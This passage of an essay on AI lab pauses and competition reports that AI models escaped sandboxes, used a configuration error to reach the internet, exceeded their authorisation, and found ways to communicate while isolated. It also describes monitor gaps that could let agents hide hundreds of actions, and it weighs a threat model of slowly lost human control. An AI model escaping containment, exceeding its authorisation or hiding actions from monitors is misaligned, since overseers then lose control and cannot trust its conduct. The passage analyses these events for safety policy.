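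OpenAI, on the other hand, did pause frontier training and move resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

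The heads of several laboratories also spoke in favour of slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Such matching promises can avoid the problem of the five companies, because each company accepts a burden on the understanding that a rival will bear it too. Admitting outside evaluators is a fairly small burden, though, compared with a long pause.

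OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. A company with a lead of even a month could stop for that long and still be ahead, so the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a delay that made it lose its position.

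OpenAI used the time to look for weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed these problems and had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing from its monitors.

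The monitors were supposed to work like the second drug, catching agents that got past the first barrier, but they also had gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. We don't know whether any agent could have used gaps in both defences together, though an agent that can plan, unlike bacteria, could look for them on purpose.

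Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count much of this as a success for resilience. The company found and repaired faults, outsiders checked some of its work, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The agents also found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, and its maintainers released new versions.

The Brotli flaw is less encouraging in one respect. A programmer had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but nobody released a new version at the time, so users kept running the faulty one for months.

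OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop, but several circumstances made stopping easier. Both pauses followed incidents with a known date and an identifiable model, and the first came about a month after the attack on Hugging Face had made the danger public. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI shelved it before release based on its own tests. That took some foresight, but the tests had still produced a definite failure that people could cite.

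The pauses also concerned training and internal use. Stopping a model in training delays the company's work and costs it money, but no hospital has to cancel operations. Withdrawing a model that thousands of hospitals rely on would be far harder, and would do more harm the longer they had relied on it.

A slow loss of human control would be much harder for a company to correct than a sudden failure. After the September incident, OpenAI's engineers could list the holes, close them, test again and restart within two weeks. A company that came to believe its customers could no longer manage without its product would have no specific holes to close. It would have to teach customers to need the product less, which means selling less of it, and a rival would readily take the business.
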